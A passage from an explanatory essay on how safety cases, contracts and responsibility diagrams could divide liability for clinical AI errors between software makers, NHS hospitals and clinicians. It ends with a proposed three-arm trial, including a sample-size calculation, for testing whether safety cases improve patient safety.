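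In England, NHS employers normally pay compensation for their clinicians' negligence, so few hospital doctors would have to pay for an AI error themselves. They could still face an inquest, a disciplinary process or their professional regulator. The argument is strongest where the clinician has no practical way to detect the error, as with a false mark on a mammogram, and weaker where the software recommends penicillin and the patient's allergy is shown on the same screen.

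A safety case can create a liability sink. For example, if the maker's hazard log lists "model recommends an unsafe dose" with "doctor reviews every dose" as the control, the maker has made the doctor responsible for catching a fault in its product. A reviewer should accept that control only if the hospital can show that doctors have the time, information and authority to review every dose. Otherwise, the maker should have to reduce the hazard in the software. Other work cited by Ryan and colleagues goes further and proposes that AI supply information instead of decisions, though an alarming risk score can influence a doctor nearly as much as a recommendation.

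### Dividing the duties

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants makers, healthcare organisations and clinicians to share responsibility for safe use. It has also proposed an AI-readiness toolkit to help organisations judge whether they can use AI safely. Before buying an alert system, for example, a hospital could use the toolkit to check whether anyone is free to respond to alerts at night. But if hospitals score themselves and nobody checks the scores, completing the toolkit could become a formality.

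The obvious worry is that sharing lets makers avoid responsibility. Ryan and colleagues discuss the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to tell who is responsible, and some unfairly escape blame while others unfairly take it. After a missed sepsis case, the maker could blame the hospital's poor monitoring, the hospital could blame the nurse, and the nurse could blame the software.

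Duties should therefore go to whoever can control the hazard, and a contract can put this in writing. For a deterioration alert, it might work like this:

| Hazard | Who can control it | What the contract could require |
|---|---|---|
| Model misses patients on dialysis | Maker | Results for this group, and a deadline for correcting the fault |
| Update doubles the false alerts | Maker and hospital | A month's notice, and the right to keep the old version meanwhile |
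| Alerts go to a phone nobody carries | Hospital | A monthly test that alerts reach a nurse |
| Nobody can tell why an alert failed | Maker and hospital | Logs that both can read |

The logs matter most to the hospital, because without them it cannot prove that the model was at fault. But a small hospital has little power to negotiate with a large software company, so the NHS would do better to write standard terms. Under English law, a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A hospital's duty to check a product should not reduce the maker's duty to sell a sound one.

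Ryan and colleagues suggest including in the safety case a diagram of who is responsible for each decision, action and omission. The diagram separates having a task, causing an outcome, being legally liable and having to justify what one did. In their scheme, an AI can cause an outcome but can never be required to justify it. They tried the method on a fatal self-driving car crash and on a clinical decision tool with biased data, and report that it exposed gaps in responsibility. Because they carried out both demonstrations themselves, the results do not show that a busy hospital team would find the same gaps.

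Courts could also use the safety case after an accident to see who had taken on which duty. Where liability depends on fault, people who can show that they assessed the risks and followed good practice have a strong defence, according to Ryan and colleagues. That rewards careful work, but it can also reward documents written mainly for lawyers. A hospital that records "we do not know whether night staff will respond in time" gives the patient's lawyer evidence to use against it. Regulators could reduce this problem by being more lenient about weaknesses that a hospital admits and plans to fix than about those it conceals.

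### What a fair test would look like

Sujan and Habli argue that healthcare is better placed than other industries to test safety cases, because its researchers have experience of evaluating complicated changes and harm to patients is common enough to measure. The NHS backlog of missing safety cases also makes a trial easier to justify. Hospitals cannot write them all at once, so researchers could choose at random which hospitals get help first and compare them with those still waiting.

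A trial that only compared help with no help would favour safety cases unfairly, because almost any extra safety work might do some good. It would need three groups, all using the same deterioration alert:

1. Hospitals in the first group carry on as they are, under the existing standards.
2. Hospitals in the second get a trained team for a fixed number of days to build a safety case with ward staff.
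3. Hospitals in the third get a team for the same number of days to follow a set process of hazard analysis and fix what it finds, with no safety argument to write.

The third group should do at least as well as the second if Leveson is right. If Sujan and Habli are right, the second group should do better, and its teams should have made more changes to the wards.

The researchers should not rely on incident reports, because a hospital that thinks harder about safety may report more incidents while harming fewer patients. Reviewers who do not know which group a hospital is in could instead check patient records for deterioration that staff acted on too late. Suppose this happens to 5% of the patients being followed, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 4%. Comparing two groups of unrelated patients would take roughly

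*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

patients in each group. But patients in the same hospital share its staff and habits, so each extra patient there adds less information. With 500 patients per hospital and a modest similarity between them (a correlation of 0.005), the number rises by a factor of 1 + 499 × 0.005, or about 3.5. Each group would then need about 23,500 patients, or 47 hospitals, and the whole trial about 141. That is a large share of England's hospitals, and telling the second group apart from the third could take even more if the difference between them is smaller.

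A much cheaper experiment could test confirmation bias first. Researchers would give teams a description of an imaginary ward and its new alert, with 10 serious hazards hidden in the details. Half of the teams would argue that the alert is safe to use, and the other half would look for ways it could hurt someone. If the teams arguing for safety found clearly fewer of the hazards, hospitals should finish looking for hazards, preferably with an outsider present, before anyone starts writing the argument.
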